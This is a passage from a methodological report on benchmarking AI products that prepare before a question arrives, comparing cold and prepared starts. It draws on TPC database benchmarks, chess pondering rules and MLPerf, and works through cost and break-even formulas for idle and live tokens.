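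The Network lists other settings that evaluators should document, including how randomly the model chooses its next token, which company serves the model, and whether its safeguards are on. The list doesn't cover work done before the prompt arrives, so an evaluator could follow it exactly and still publish the misleading table for Products A and B.

Two of the Network's broader principles do apply to preparation: comparability, which means that a test should support a meaningful comparison between models, and external validity, which means that test conditions should be close to real use. The Network says evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but how far they standardise the conditions for producing answers should depend on their goal. The two principles conflict for Product B, because a cold start gives a cleaner comparison with A, while a prepared start is closer to what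 customers experience. Evaluators can decide which principle takes priority by first choosing the claim they want the score to support.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns models, not whole AI systems. It still says that risk assessment should include the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the "computing resources available at inference", as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk.

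This principle does not explicitly include preparation, but it can be read broadly enough to cover it. A model performs inference when it writes notes overnight, just as it does when it answers a question. A provider that sells background preparation as a feature could hardly call it unforeseeable. However, a provider could argue that the phrase refers only to computation during the task.

Time horizons, now among the most widely quoted measures of AI ability, raise the same question. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents evidence from capability evaluations of public models. A time horizon from such tests is a claim about the model. Readers can't tell from the number of hours alone how many tokens the model could use or whether it had seen any of the material in advance. They would need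 to know both to apply the figure to a product that has studied a company's codebase for a month.

### Why safety decisions need a ceiling claim

When a developer or government decides whether a system is safe to release, it needs to know whether someone could use the system to do serious harm. That person may be willing to spend far more than a typical customer, so a low score at a small budget is weak evidence of safety.

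*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much a small live budget can understate capability. It measures the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Small budgets rule out the longest tasks first. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

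The token budget also affected how fast the field appeared to be advancing. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An agency that tested only with a low token budget would underestimate both what current models can do and how fast models are improving.

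These differences can change a decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. The institute asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and says only some do.

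More computation helps only on some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code.

Both AISI posts are about computation that an agent uses while working on a task, and neither mentions preparation. McFadyen and colleagues, at the same institute, set token limits per attempt and count everything the model reads or writes during the attempt. If a system started with prepared notes, this method would count the tokens used to read the notes but not those used to write them.

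A small test can also understate what a deployed system can do by leaving out preparation. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to any system that scores 70% or more on a test of dangerous ability, and the scores match those of Products A and B. A cold start with 2,000 live tokens gives 60%, so the developer adds no safeguards. Once deployed, the same model studies its material in advance and scores 75% with the same live budget.

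A larger live budget would have revealed the problem here, since the model without notes also reaches 75% at 10,000 tokens. A larger budget will often help in this way, because a model with enough time can usually do the same reading and reasoning after the question arrives, much as ordinary planning matched IdleSpec. A cold start with a large live budget is therefore a reasonable first test of the ceiling, and much better than one with a small budget.

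A score meant to show the most that can be reached may still be too low if the deployed system has material that the test leaves out, such as months of conversations or lessons from earlier tasks. The score also can't show how quickly the system could act after preparing. An agent that has already mapped a company's network may finish a task in minutes that would otherwise take hours, and a safety team that relies on having hours to notice needs to know about that difference.

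A tester could establish a ceiling in two stages. The first uses a cold start and raises the live budget until accuracy stops improving. AISI is developing a similar check to find what it calls minimum informative budgets. The second stage, which is a proposal rather than established practice, gives the system its context in advance and tries several idle budgets, each with the same range of live budgets. The tester should keep the best result, which may not come from the largest idle budget. In the math experiments, five parallel sets of notes generally beat ten.

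The second stage is expensive because each idle budget produces different notes and so needs its own set of runs. Within one budget, a single long run can supply most of a scaling curve, because the tester can record how many tokens the system had used when it solved each task. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public ranking, with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Testing four idle budgets on that scale would cost roughly four times as much, plus the cost of the preparation. A safety team with limited money could reserve the second stage for systems whose cold-start results come close to a threshold.

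The tester should also put some effort into getting the system to prepare well. A poor instruction for writing notes can hide an ability just as a poor instruction for answering can. The International Network recommends refining prompts and settings on one group of test items and taking the final score from another. For preparation, the two groups should use different documents as well as different questions. Otherwise the tester may refine the instruction to suit the test documents, and the score will be too high.

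Results at small live budgets still matter for safety. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of the curve indicates what people with few resources could do with a model, while the high end indicates what well-funded groups could do. But notes can be copied, so one group could pay for extensive preparation and pass the notes to someone who can afford only a few thousand live tokens. A cold-start curve would then underestimate what that person could do, even if every point on it were accurate.

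## Set the starting state and say what may be prepared

After choosing a claim, the tester has to write down what the system will have when each question arrives. For Product B, "prepared start" is too vague. B might have had a contract for ten minutes or ten days, with or without web access, and with or without a hint about the questions. Each combination could give a different score, and readers who don't know which one the tester used can't repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to them.

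### What the protocol has to fix

The protocol should first specify what material the system receives before the question. For the property manager's assistant, this could be the lease alone or the lease plus the office's email about it. The extra material can make a question much easier to predict. For example, if an email mentions that the tenant has found a job in another city, a good system will prepare for a question about ending the lease early.

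The protocol also has to set how much time passes between the context arriving and the question arriving. This limit is separate from the idle budget because products do their background work on different schedules. If the lease arrives at nine in the morning and the question at noon, a product that does background work only at night has no chance to prepare, however many idle tokens the tester allows.

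Tools also need a rule, and the simplest is to allow the same ones during preparation and answering. If a system can search the web while it prepares but not while it answers, its notes can bring web results into a test meant to exclude them.

It also matters what the system may store and whether it can still consult the original document. The models in the math experiments had only their notes, but a product that keeps the contract on file can check it again. A limit on the size of the notes matters too, since without one a system could store a draft answer to every question it can generate.

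The system may also have information about the upcoming questions. A tester could tell it nothing, name the topic, or show it sample questions. A system told to prepare for questions about early termination can use its whole idle budget on a few clauses. For the competition problems, Lin and colleagues told the model to guess what might follow, which reveals much less about the questions.

Finally, the protocol has to specify when the tester wipes the system's state. Suppose a test has five questions about each contract. If the system keeps its work on the first question, it no longer starts cold on the second. Wiping the state after every question prevents this. In a prepared start, the tester can save a copy of the state when preparation ends and restore it before each question, so that the system answers all five from the same notes.

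### Two specimen protocols

No standard provides wording for these settings, so the examples below are proposals. They describe a test with 40 contracts and five questions about each, and their limits are illustrative.

**Cold start**

1. Start a fresh copy of the system for every question, with no memory, files or notes from earlier use.
2. Send the contract and the question together.
3. Let the system generate up to 2,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. It may search the contract and run code, but it may not use the web.
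4. Save the answer and delete the copy.
5. Label the result "cold start, 2,000 live tokens".

**Prepared start**

1. Start a fresh copy of the system for every contract. Upload the contract, and tell the system only that a user will ask about it.
2. Allow 72 hours and up to 20,000 idle tokens, with the same tools as in the cold start.
3. Let the system keep the contract and up to 5,000 tokens of written notes. Do not let it retrain the model.
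4. After 72 hours, stop all background work and save a copy of the state. Only then draw the questions, from a pool that the developer has not seen.
5. Restore the saved copy before each question, and allow the same 2,000 live tokens as in the cold start.
6. Label the result "prepared start, 72 hours, up to 20,000 idle tokens per contract, 2,000 live tokens", and state how many idle tokens the system used.

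If both tests use the same contracts and questions, the difference between the two scores is an estimate of what preparation contributed.

A tester outside the company may be able to control the 72 hours but not the idle tokens, so the label should then list the idle budget as unknown. The tester may also be unable to save and restore a product's state. Opening five accounts per contract, one for each question, has much the same effect, but each account will prepare separately and may end up with different notes.

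### How precomputed answers broke a database benchmark

Database companies had a very similar problem in the 1990s. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that sets database benchmarks, designed TPC-D to time 17 complex queries about a company's business. The council intended the benchmark to represent ad hoc use, in which people send queries nobody has foreseen.

Vendors then introduced materialized views, which are stored tables of totals that the database computes before anyone asks for them. Oracle's best time on one TPC-D query fell from 1,315.5 seconds in April 1998 to 0.75 seconds in February 1999, a speedup of about 1,750 times, according to ESJ's *Microsoft Meets Oracle Challenge (Sort of)* (1999). Both machines had 64 processors, and the later machine's clock speed was only 19% higher, so hardware can explain very little of the change. ESJ's *A Benchmark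 Battle Broadens* (1999) reports that IBM, which had the same technique, said its database ran the query in less than a second.

Microsoft's database did not yet support materialized views. In November 1998 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had offered a million dollars to anyone who could run the query on Microsoft's product no more than 100 times slower than on Oracle's. Microsoft responded with its own test and argued that a test of ad hoc queries should not allow precomputed totals.

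The council's administrator agreed with much of this but did not accuse anyone of cheating. Shanley (1999), in *TPC Benchmark Status*, explained that the technique moved much of the work from the timed queries to the earlier phase when the vendor loads the data. Council members agreed that it was valuable to customers. Shanley added that every vendor could use it under the existing rules, so the results could still be compared fairly. But the results no longer described the use that TPC-D was supposed to represent.

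The same distinction applies to Products A and B. A's developer is also free to add overnight preparation, so B's 15-point lead may be fair as a competitive result. But a customer can't tell from that lead how B handles a contract it has just received. In ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999), industry analyst Mike Schiff similarly warned database buyers that stored summaries are excellent when users know their queries in advance, but don't help when whoever set them up guessed the queries wrong.

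### The rules that separated TPC-H from TPC-R

In 1999 the council's members replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks, TPC-H for ad hoc queries and TPC-R for routine business reports. Only TPC-R allowed vendors to compute answers in advance. The May issue of Shanley's *TPC Benchmark Status* explains that the two benchmarks use the same database and scoring method, but that their scores should not be compared with each other.

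TPC-H allows some preparation. Under its rules (TPC, 2022), a vendor may build indexes, which help the database find rows quickly, but each index may cover only certain key or date columns from a single table. A stored table that combines several tables and adds up the sales in advance would break this rule. The vendor may also tune the system for ad hoc work in general, using only what a competent administrator could learn from public documentation. The vendor may not take special advantage of the particular queries in the benchmark.

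AI products need a similar rule, because even a product that does no overnight preparation has to process an uploaded file before it accepts a question, for example by converting a PDF to text and building a search index. A cold start could allow both steps, as long as the report mentions them, and forbid any summary, inference or draft answer that a model writes about the contents. This proposal is based on an analogy with TPC-H, and some cases will be hard to classify, such as an index that includes a model-written description of each section.

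The TPC-H rules also make precomputation difficult to hide. Each query has blanks, such as a date or a region, which a program fills with random values. The program's starting number is the time the database finished loading, to the second, so the vendor can't know the values while it is still preparing. Step 4 of the prepared-start protocol applies the same idea by drawing the questions only after background work has stopped.

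Between loading and the timed test, the vendor may take only steps that are unlikely to improve the result, such as making a backup, and must disclose them. An independent auditor then checks the result. The auditor must have no financial stake in it and must not have advised the vendor on performance. The auditor's checklist includes comparing the stored structures at the end of loading with those at the end of the test, to catch any that the database built during the test and reused for later queries. Someone testing an AI system who has access to its files can likewise compare the system's notes before and after the questions.

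Another rule bans what the council calls a "benchmark special", a feature whose main purpose is to improve the score without helping real customers. Auditors do not have to prove intent. They weigh signs such as whether the feature is generally available and documented, whether customers use it, and whether it exploits the limited set of queries. A preparation mode that an AI developer switches on only for testers would fail on most of these counts.

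Even these rules have a weakness, because vendors know the general form of all 22 TPC-H queries. Nambiar and Poess acknowledged in *The Making of TPC-DS* (2006) that engineers could tune their systems to those forms and artificially raise their scores. They also noted that real companies use summary tables, so TPC-H leaves out part of what customers get.

### Why TPC-R failed and what came next

TPC-R was designed to cover that part, but hardly anyone used it. By mid-October 1999, four companies or partnerships had published TPC-H results, but only NCR had published a TPC-R result, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Shiloh, W2K Advanced Server Get Serious Test* (1999). Nambiar and Poess say TPC dropped TPC-R in January 2006 because it had never attracted notable attention, but TPC lists it as obsolete from January 2005.

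Neither source explains the lack of interest. One plausible reason is that the contest had become dull, because every vendor's times approach zero when all of them can store nearly all the answers. Running a benchmark was also expensive, and a vendor that had to choose one may have preferred the test that customers found harder to dismiss.

The next benchmark, TPC-DS, put prepared and unprepared queries back into a single test. Nambiar and Poess describe the 2006 design, in which an imaginary retailer sells through shops, a catalogue and a website. Vendors may build elaborate summaries of the catalogue data, which is about a quarter of the total, but only basic structures for the rest.

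The design also makes vendors pay for preparation. In its main formula, performance is the number of queries divided by the time taken, and the time includes part of the loading phase:

score = SF × 3,600 × 198 × S / (T₁ + T_DM + T₂ + 0.01 × S × T_Load)

SF is the size of the database, and S is the number of simulated users, each of whom runs 99 queries twice. T₁ and T₂ are the times in seconds for the two rounds of queries, T_DM is the time for updating the data between them, and T_Load is the loading time. With seven users, 7% of the loading time counts. This percentage grows in proportion to S, so each query adds the same small share of the loading time, and a vendor can't reduce the effect of loading on the score by simulating more users. Nambiar and Poess admit that the percentage may sound arbitrary, but if no loading time counted, as in TPC-D, vendors could add unlimited summaries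 without the extra loading time lowering their scores.

The second round of queries prevents a vendor from putting off updates to its summaries when the data changes. AI testers could use a similar check. In a test of contracts, the tester could amend some of them after preparation and ask about the amended clauses. A system that relied on old notes would then give wrong answers, as it would for a real customer.

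TPC-DS has lasted much longer than TPC-R. TPC (2024) issued version 4.0.0 of its specification in November 2024.

### Thinking on the opponent's time

Chess programs, or engines, can prepare too. While the opponent is thinking, an engine can predict the opponent's move and start working on its reply. Chess programmers call this pondering. If the prediction is right, the engine has a head start, but otherwise most of the work is wasted.

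CCRL, a group of testers that ranks chess engines, switches pondering off. It also limits two aids that engines consult instead of calculating moves. An opening book is a list of good first moves, and CCRL disables each engine's own book and gives both players the same general one, which covers at most 12 moves per side. Endgame tables give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, and CCRL allows tables for up to five pieces. CCRL also bars engines from learning from one game to the next, which would be a form of carry-over. These conditions are stable. A CCRL list computed in November 2025, which appears in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025), still has the heading "Ponder off".

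CCRL has little to investigate because its testers run the games themselves. They turn the features off, make any learning files read-only, and leave out of the ranking any engine with a built-in book they can't disable. This last rule would be harder to apply to AI products, because leaving out every assistant whose background work testers can't turn off might exclude the ones most people use.

Some chess enthusiasts object to these restrictions. Walker, in *Question to all testers*, asked why anyone would test programs under conditions they weren't designed for, since nobody would accept such limits in a tournament for prize money. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, replied that in a tournament you would want every little advantage for your engine, but CCRL was trying to measure the strength of the engine itself. Walker's claim was about the whole product, while Banks's was about the part of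 it that corresponds to the model.

When Michel asked a chess forum *How much elo is pondering worth?* in 2013, Adam Hair reported that the engine Gaviota had gained 66 Elo points from pondering, based on 750 games with it and 750 without. A 66-point lead means an expected score of about 59% against the weaker player. The gain was larger than others expected, because doubling an engine's thinking time was worth about 70 points at that speed of play and engines guessed an unrelated opponent's move about 60% of the time, which suggested a gain of about 45 points. The margin of error was wide enough to include 45. The conditions were also not quite equal, because the games without pondering ran three at a time on the same computer, while the others left two of its processor cores unused.

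Other estimates were lower. Another participant in the discussion had measured a time saving of about 30%, which he estimated was worth 20 points or slightly more. Quisinsky, in *SWCR-64*, recalled gains of 24 and 29 points from tests of 300 and 450 games. All these figures come from informal experiments on older engines, so they support only the rough conclusion that pondering gave a modest but useful advantage.

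The advantage is modest partly because an engine can ponder only while its opponent thinks. As Michel noted, this means pondering can at most roughly double the engine's thinking time. AI products have no such limit. Product B uses ten times as many tokens to prepare each contract as it is allowed to use on a question, and its developer could raise that to a thousand times. A rule that ignores preparation would therefore distort a test of AI products more than it would a chess ranking.

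Chess also shows how a test can make guessing too easy. In *Higher than expected by me efficiency of Ponder ON*, a discussion of games between two copies of one engine, participants suggested that an engine correctly guesses the moves of its own copy more often than those of a different engine. For the same reason, a tester should be wary of having a model write the questions used to test its own preparation.

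### Fixed inputs and labelled divisions in MLPerf

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and software run AI models. AIwire (2025) reports that each benchmark specifies the exact version of the model, the input data, the required accuracy and the preprocessing, which turns raw data into a form the model can use. Specifying the preprocessing matters for the same reason as separating indexing from note-writing. If each company chose its own preprocessing, two results for the same model could include different amounts of work.

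Companies can enter one of two divisions. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that the closed division requires the same model as the official example so that hardware and software can be compared on equal terms. The open division allows new ideas by letting companies use another model or retrain the original one. AIwire notes that results from the open division are not directly comparable.

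MLCommons checks the closed division more strictly. Its *Submission Guidelines* require extra compliance runs there but not in the open division, which also has no minimum accuracy. Its general rules allow source code to be inspected, and a review committee oversees the process. An AI product test could likewise check hardest where it promises equal conditions. Developers entering a cold start would have to show that the system held no notes, while those entering a prepared start would mainly have to disclose what the system did.

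MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also say that anyone who compares two results must clearly identify certain differences, including any difference in division, in the main text, table or figure, not just in a footnote. A similar rule would have required the label "prepared start" beside Product B's 75%.

### Forbid preparation, separate it or give everyone the same budget

The simplest choice is to forbid preparation, as TPC-H largely does and CCRL does with pondering. This suits a claim about the model, and it lets a tester compare systems without measuring what they do in the background. But the result leaves out a feature customers may be paying for.

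Giving every system the same idle budget may not make the comparison fairer. One participant in Michel's discussion argued that if both chess engines ponder, the comparison between them should not change at all. That is roughly plausible for engines that ponder in the same way, but AI products differ much more. Product A can't use an idle budget, so giving it 20,000 tokens changes nothing. The choice of budget could also decide the winner, because a larger budget might help one product and harm another. Testers also can't enforce a token limit on background work they can't see.

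An equal idle budget works best when the tester controls both systems and is comparing how well two models prepare. Even then, a maximum is better than a required amount, because a model that stops early when it has nothing useful left to add is preparing well.

For a public comparison of products, separate classes are usually the best choice. The prepared class could fall out of use, as TPC-R did, if it relied on developers to run the test and publish their own results. Most vendors didn't do so for TPC-R. An independent tester can avoid this dependence by running every product in both classes, whether or not the developers are interested. If developers submit their own results, the organiser can require a cold-start score with every prepared one.

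The other objection is that people want a single number. The council's TPC-D benchmark reported one score for a single user and another for many users at once. Shanley wrote that the pair had "generated more confusion than illumination", and the new benchmarks combined the two scores. Nambiar and Poess add that when a benchmark has several scores, each vendor can advertise the one on which it does best.

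A single ranking of AI products would nevertheless have to decide how much a prepared score counts relative to a cold one, and no weight suits both the customers who ask straight away and those who wait. The council itself combined scores only within each benchmark and told readers not to compare TPC-H with TPC-R. Testers of AI products could follow that example and publish one score per class, with a heading that tells customers which column applies to them:

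| Product | Contract arrives with the question | Contract arrives three days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 75% |

The table uses the earlier invented figures and assumes that B does as well as A without its notes. It gives both kinds of customer the information they need and shows that B's advantage comes from preparing.

A tester who can't afford to test every product twice could borrow the mixed design of TPC-DS. For each product, the tester would upload a random half of the contracts three days early and send the other half along with the questions. One round of questions then gives both scores. One half may happen to contain easier contracts, so the estimate of what preparation added will be less precise than if every contract appeared in both conditions. The tester would also have to keep the halves in separate accounts, or notes on the early contracts could help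 with the late ones.

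## Count and price the compute spent before and after the question

A buyer can see from the label on a prepared start how many idle tokens a product could use, but not whether they were worth paying for. For the buyer to judge that, the tester has to record the compute the product used before and after the question, price it, and count how many questions shared the preparation.

### What to record in each phase

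No standard log exists for this purpose, so the one below is a proposal.

| Record | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | The contract, earlier notes and tool results, each time the model reads them | The question, the notes and any part of the contract the model reads again |
| Tokens written | The notes and the reasoning behind them | The answer and any hidden reasoning |
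| Cached tokens | Input the provider had already processed and bills at a lower rate | The same |
| Tool calls | Number, type and any fee | The same |
| Elapsed time | From the arrival of the contract to the end of background work | From the arrival of the question to the end of the answer |
| Money | Total cost, with the date of the price list | The same |
| Unused work | Contracts nobody asked about, discarded drafts, notes that no answer drew on | Failed and retried calls |

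The log should include the tokens a system reads as well as those it writes, because a system that writes one page of notes may have read the contract ten times first. If the products run different models, the counts also need a common unit, since models split text into tokens differently. For this reason, *Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports generation speeds in one standard token, although providers generally bill in each model's own tokens.

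Preparation that goes unused is easy to leave out of the count because no answer is attached to it. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents cheaply, counts the cost of every model call an experiment causes, including failed, retried, delegated and abandoned work. Testers can apply the same rule to preparation.

The log should record how much compute the system used, as well as its limit. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested AI agents on chip design with budgets for tokens, time and tool calls. The software checked these budgets only between steps, so a single long call could run past the limit before the next check. Background work can overrun in the same way, so a system with a limit of 20,000 idle tokens might use 30,000.

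A tester can prevent this by capping each call at the remaining budget, but the cap may cut a model off before it answers. When Bhadra capped replies at 4,096 tokens, GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 of 60 tasks. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, this never happened, and GPT-5 rose from fifth place to first among seven models. Bhadra warns that other conditions changed between the two runs, so the cap may not explain the whole difference. Still, a report should give the cap and the number of answers it cut off.

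### Why tokens, money and waiting time disagree

To reach 75% accuracy, Product A needs about 10,000 live tokens per question, while Product B needs 2,000 plus 20,000 idle tokens to prepare the contract. At 100 tokens a second, the customer waits 100 seconds for Product A and 20 seconds for Product B. But if the customer asks only one question about the contract, Product B uses 22,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 for Product A. Which product costs less depends on the price of an idle token.

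Measured token counts can rank models differently from cost or running time. On Bhadra's 60 design tasks, GPT-5-mini used 41% more tokens than Claude Opus 4.8 but cost less than a quarter as much. On a separate set of eight repair tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 42% more tokens than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the median run but took about a third less time.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill either. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) ran the same simple agent with different models on scientific research tasks. Two of the weaker models cost 3 to 25 times less per token than two stronger ones, but running the agent with the weaker models cost twice as much because they often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

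The measure used should depend on the claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers comparing models have good reason to avoid dollar figures, because prices fall over time and economies of scale let some developers charge less. A buyer choosing a product needs dollar figures, and substitutes such as model size can mislead.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend publishing token counts beside the dollar figures, so that later readers can calculate the cost at current prices. Dollar amounts can go out of date quickly. In Conn's figures, a set of coding tasks with a budget of $0.65 at the originally recorded prices needed only $0.13 at the prices OpenAI published on August 16, 2026.

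### The cost per question and the break-even point

Suppose a product prepares C contexts and receives Q questions about them in total. It uses S idle tokens on each context and b live tokens on each question. If an idle token costs one unit and a live token costs t units, the total cost is C·S + Q·t·b. Dividing by Q gives the average:

cost per question = S/n + t·b

Here n is Q/C, the mean number of questions per prepared context. The term S/n is the preparation cost per question, which shrinks as more questions share the same notes, while t·b stays the same however many questions there are.

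A product that doesn't prepare pays t·B per question, where B is the live budget it needs to reach the same accuracy. (This B is a number of tokens, not Product B.) The two products cost the same when

S/n + t·b = t·B

which gives the break-even number of questions per context:

n* = S / (t·(B − b))

Preparation is cheaper when n is above n* and more expensive when n is below it.

For the two contract products, S is 20,000, b is 2,000 and B is 10,000. If live and idle tokens cost the same, t is 1 and n* is 20,000/8,000, or 2.5. If a live token costs ten times as much as an idle one, n* is 0.25. The table gives the cost per question in units of one idle token.

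| Questions per contract (n) | Product A, t = 1 | Product B, t = 1 | Product A, t = 10 | Product B, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 52,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 22,000 |

With one question per contract, Product B costs more than twice as much as Product A at t = 1 and less than half as much at t = 10. Changing the price weight t alone changes which product is cheaper, so a cost comparison that doesn't state t is hard to interpret.

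The top row describes a customer who uploads 100 contracts and asks two questions about each of 20 of them. That makes 40 questions for 100 prepared contracts, so n is 0.4, and Product B spends 50,000 idle tokens for every question it answers. A tester who counted only the 20 contracts with questions would calculate n as 2 and report 10,000 idle tokens per question, a fifth of the true figure. This mistake is easy to make because benchmarks normally have questions about every document. The tester has to get n from records of real use, or report the result for several values of n.

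S can also be larger than it looks. If the customer amends a contract and the product prepares it again, the second round adds to S. If the amendment arrives before anyone asks a question, the first round was wasted.

The break-even point is sensitive to errors in accuracy because the tester reads B off Product A's scaling curve. Product A gains 6.5 percentage points per doubling of its live budget. If Product B's true accuracy were 73%, Product A could match it with 8,000 tokens, and n* at t = 1 would be 3.3. If it were 77%, Product A would need about 12,300 tokens, and n* would be just under 2. An error of two points in either direction is quite possible with 200 questions, so a report should give a range for n*.

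Sometimes there is no break-even point. If Product A can't reach 75% at any live budget, B doesn't exist, and the buyer has to decide what the extra accuracy is worth. If B is no larger than b, the notes save nothing after the question, so no number of questions can recover what was spent preparing them. This second case could happen at the high end of the curve, as it did in the math experiments.

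Outside testers often can't see S, but they can calculate its break-even value, n·t·(B − b). Preparation saves money only if S is below that value. With one question per contract and t = 1, Product B is cheaper only if it uses fewer than 8,000 idle tokens per contract. With ten questions, the limit is 80,000. A buyer can ask the developer whether the product stays below the limit.

The same calculation works in dollars, as a comparison of fixed and variable costs. Kapoor and colleagues used it for agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. Spending about $2.71 in advance to find a better prompt for GPT-3.5, instead of about $0.03 with a standard method, cut the cost per task from about 0.38 cents to 0.17 cents. The extra spending paid for itself after about 1,275 tasks. That is many more than 2.5, but the prompt can be reused for every task the agent does, while notes on a contract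 help only with questions about that contract.

### How much cheaper is an idle token?

Lin and colleagues set t at 10 because users are waiting for the live tokens, and running a model for fast responses can cost roughly ten times as much. Hardware can generate text for many requests at once, which makes each token cheaper but each request slower. Background work can wait until there are enough requests to fill the machine.

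The study used another model to write about ten extra questions for each of 1,595 word-problem contexts, to test how costs fell as questions shared a context. With ten questions per context, costs were up to 2.5 times lower than the paper's "single-query baseline". Preparation compared less favourably on total cost when there were few questions per context.

The meaning of the 2.5 depends on that baseline. If it means a prepared system that answers one question per context, the formula gives

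(S + t·b) / (S/10 + t·b) = 2.5

and therefore S = 2·t·b. The notes for a context would then cost twice as much as answering one question from them. On this reading, the figure measures how much a prepared system saves by reusing its notes. It doesn't show that the system is 2.5 times cheaper than one that never prepares.

A weight of 10 is reasonable for a provider that would otherwise have to reserve fast hardware for the work. A provider whose servers are idle at night might justify a higher weight, since the extra cost would be mostly electricity. But this advantage shrinks if many products start preparing answers overnight, because fewer servers would be idle.

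For customers who pay by the token, a t of 10 is usually too high. A developer who runs preparation through an ordinary service pays the same for idle and live tokens, so t is 1. The batch services that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2024 charged half the usual price for work that could take up to 24 hours, so t was 2. At that price, n* for Product B is 1.25, and a customer with one question per contract would still pay less for Product A, though the same customer would pay less for Product B if t were 10.

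Users value quick answers, which is a good reason to report waiting time. But a tester who reports it separately shouldn't also raise the weight t to account for it, because the same benefit would then count twice.

A claim about a model should use t = 1, since it concerns the amount of computation, not its price. A claim about a product should use the ratio of live to idle token prices that the customer pays. In either case, the report can also give the value of t at which the result of the comparison changes, S/(n·(B − b)). With one question per contract, Product B becomes cheaper once a live token costs more than 2.5 times as much as an idle one, a threshold readers can compare with their own prices.

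### Prompt caching

The formula so far counts only the tokens a product writes, but the tokens it reads also cost money. Before a model can answer a question about a contract, it has to process the whole contract. Many providers save the intermediate results of this processing and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes reading the same text again much cheaper.

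Conn gives OpenAI's August 2026 prices for a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A million input tokens cost $0.20 without caching. Writing them to the cache costs $0.25, and reading them back costs $0.02. A million output tokens cost $1.20.

These prices make it possible to add reading to the example. Suppose the contract is 40,000 tokens long, Product B's notes are 5,000 tokens long, and the customer asks ten questions in quick succession. Product B reads the contract once while preparing, and idle tokens get no discount. The total cost of ten questions, in cents, including preparation, would be:

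| | Product A | Product B, notes only | Product B, notes and contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 20.0 | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| With caching | 13.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

If Product B answers from its notes alone, caching reduces its advantage from a factor of 3.0 to 2.4, because caching makes Product A's repeated reading cheaper. If Product B rereads the contract for each question, caching increases its advantage from a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Leaving out caching can therefore favour either product.

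Caching is a kind of preparation, since the provider processes the text before the later question arrives. The model still receives the same text, though, so caching should affect cost and waiting time but not accuracy. A run with caching still counts as a cold start, as long as the tester has deleted any notes.

Caching can distort the cost of a test. Providers usually discard cached results after a period without use. A tester who asks five questions about a contract within a minute may get the discount for cached tokens on four of them, while a customer who asks one question a week gets no discount. The tester should either space the questions as customers would or calculate the cost from the log, using the share of cached tokens that customers typically get.

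### What public rankings count

The number of questions per document in a benchmark can also distort costs. NovelQA gives the model a long novel together with all the questions about it, which range from 5 to 100 per novel. Kapoor and colleagues considered this a good way to test models but a misleading guide for someone building a product that answers questions about novels.

One study compared a model that read each novel in full with a system that indexed the novel in advance and retrieved ten short passages for each question. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 67.8% and 67.9%. On the whole benchmark of 88 novels and about 2,300 questions, full reading cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80. But for a single question about a new novel, full reading cost $1.115, about 22 times the $0.051 cost of retrieval.

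The retrieval system follows the same cost formula, in dollars instead of tokens. Indexing a novel cost $0.0285 and each question cost $0.0222, so the cost per question is $0.051 for one question and about $0.023 for 26. The full-reading system also had a large cost per novel, which the benchmark spread over an average of 26 questions, but a user who asks one question at a time pays it every time. Few real users would ask 26 questions at once, so the benchmark hid most of the retrieval system's advantage.

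Kapoor and colleagues used prices from May 2024 that didn't include a discount for cached text. With a 90% discount like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, a follow-up question soon after the first would cost about $0.11 with full reading. That is still about five times the cost of retrieval, down from 22 times.

In AstaBench, Bragg and colleagues calculate every agent's cost from one saved copy of a public price list, and they recalculate all the results whenever they replace the copy. Two agents tested months apart therefore remain comparable even if prices change. They include caching discounts but not discounts for batch processing or slower service.

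This is sensible for agents that start work when the task arrives. But for a product that prepares answers in advance, it leaves out the discount that idle work is most likely to get, which in effect sets t to 1. A frozen list can handle preparation if it has separate prices for live and delayed work and the log records which phase each token belongs to.

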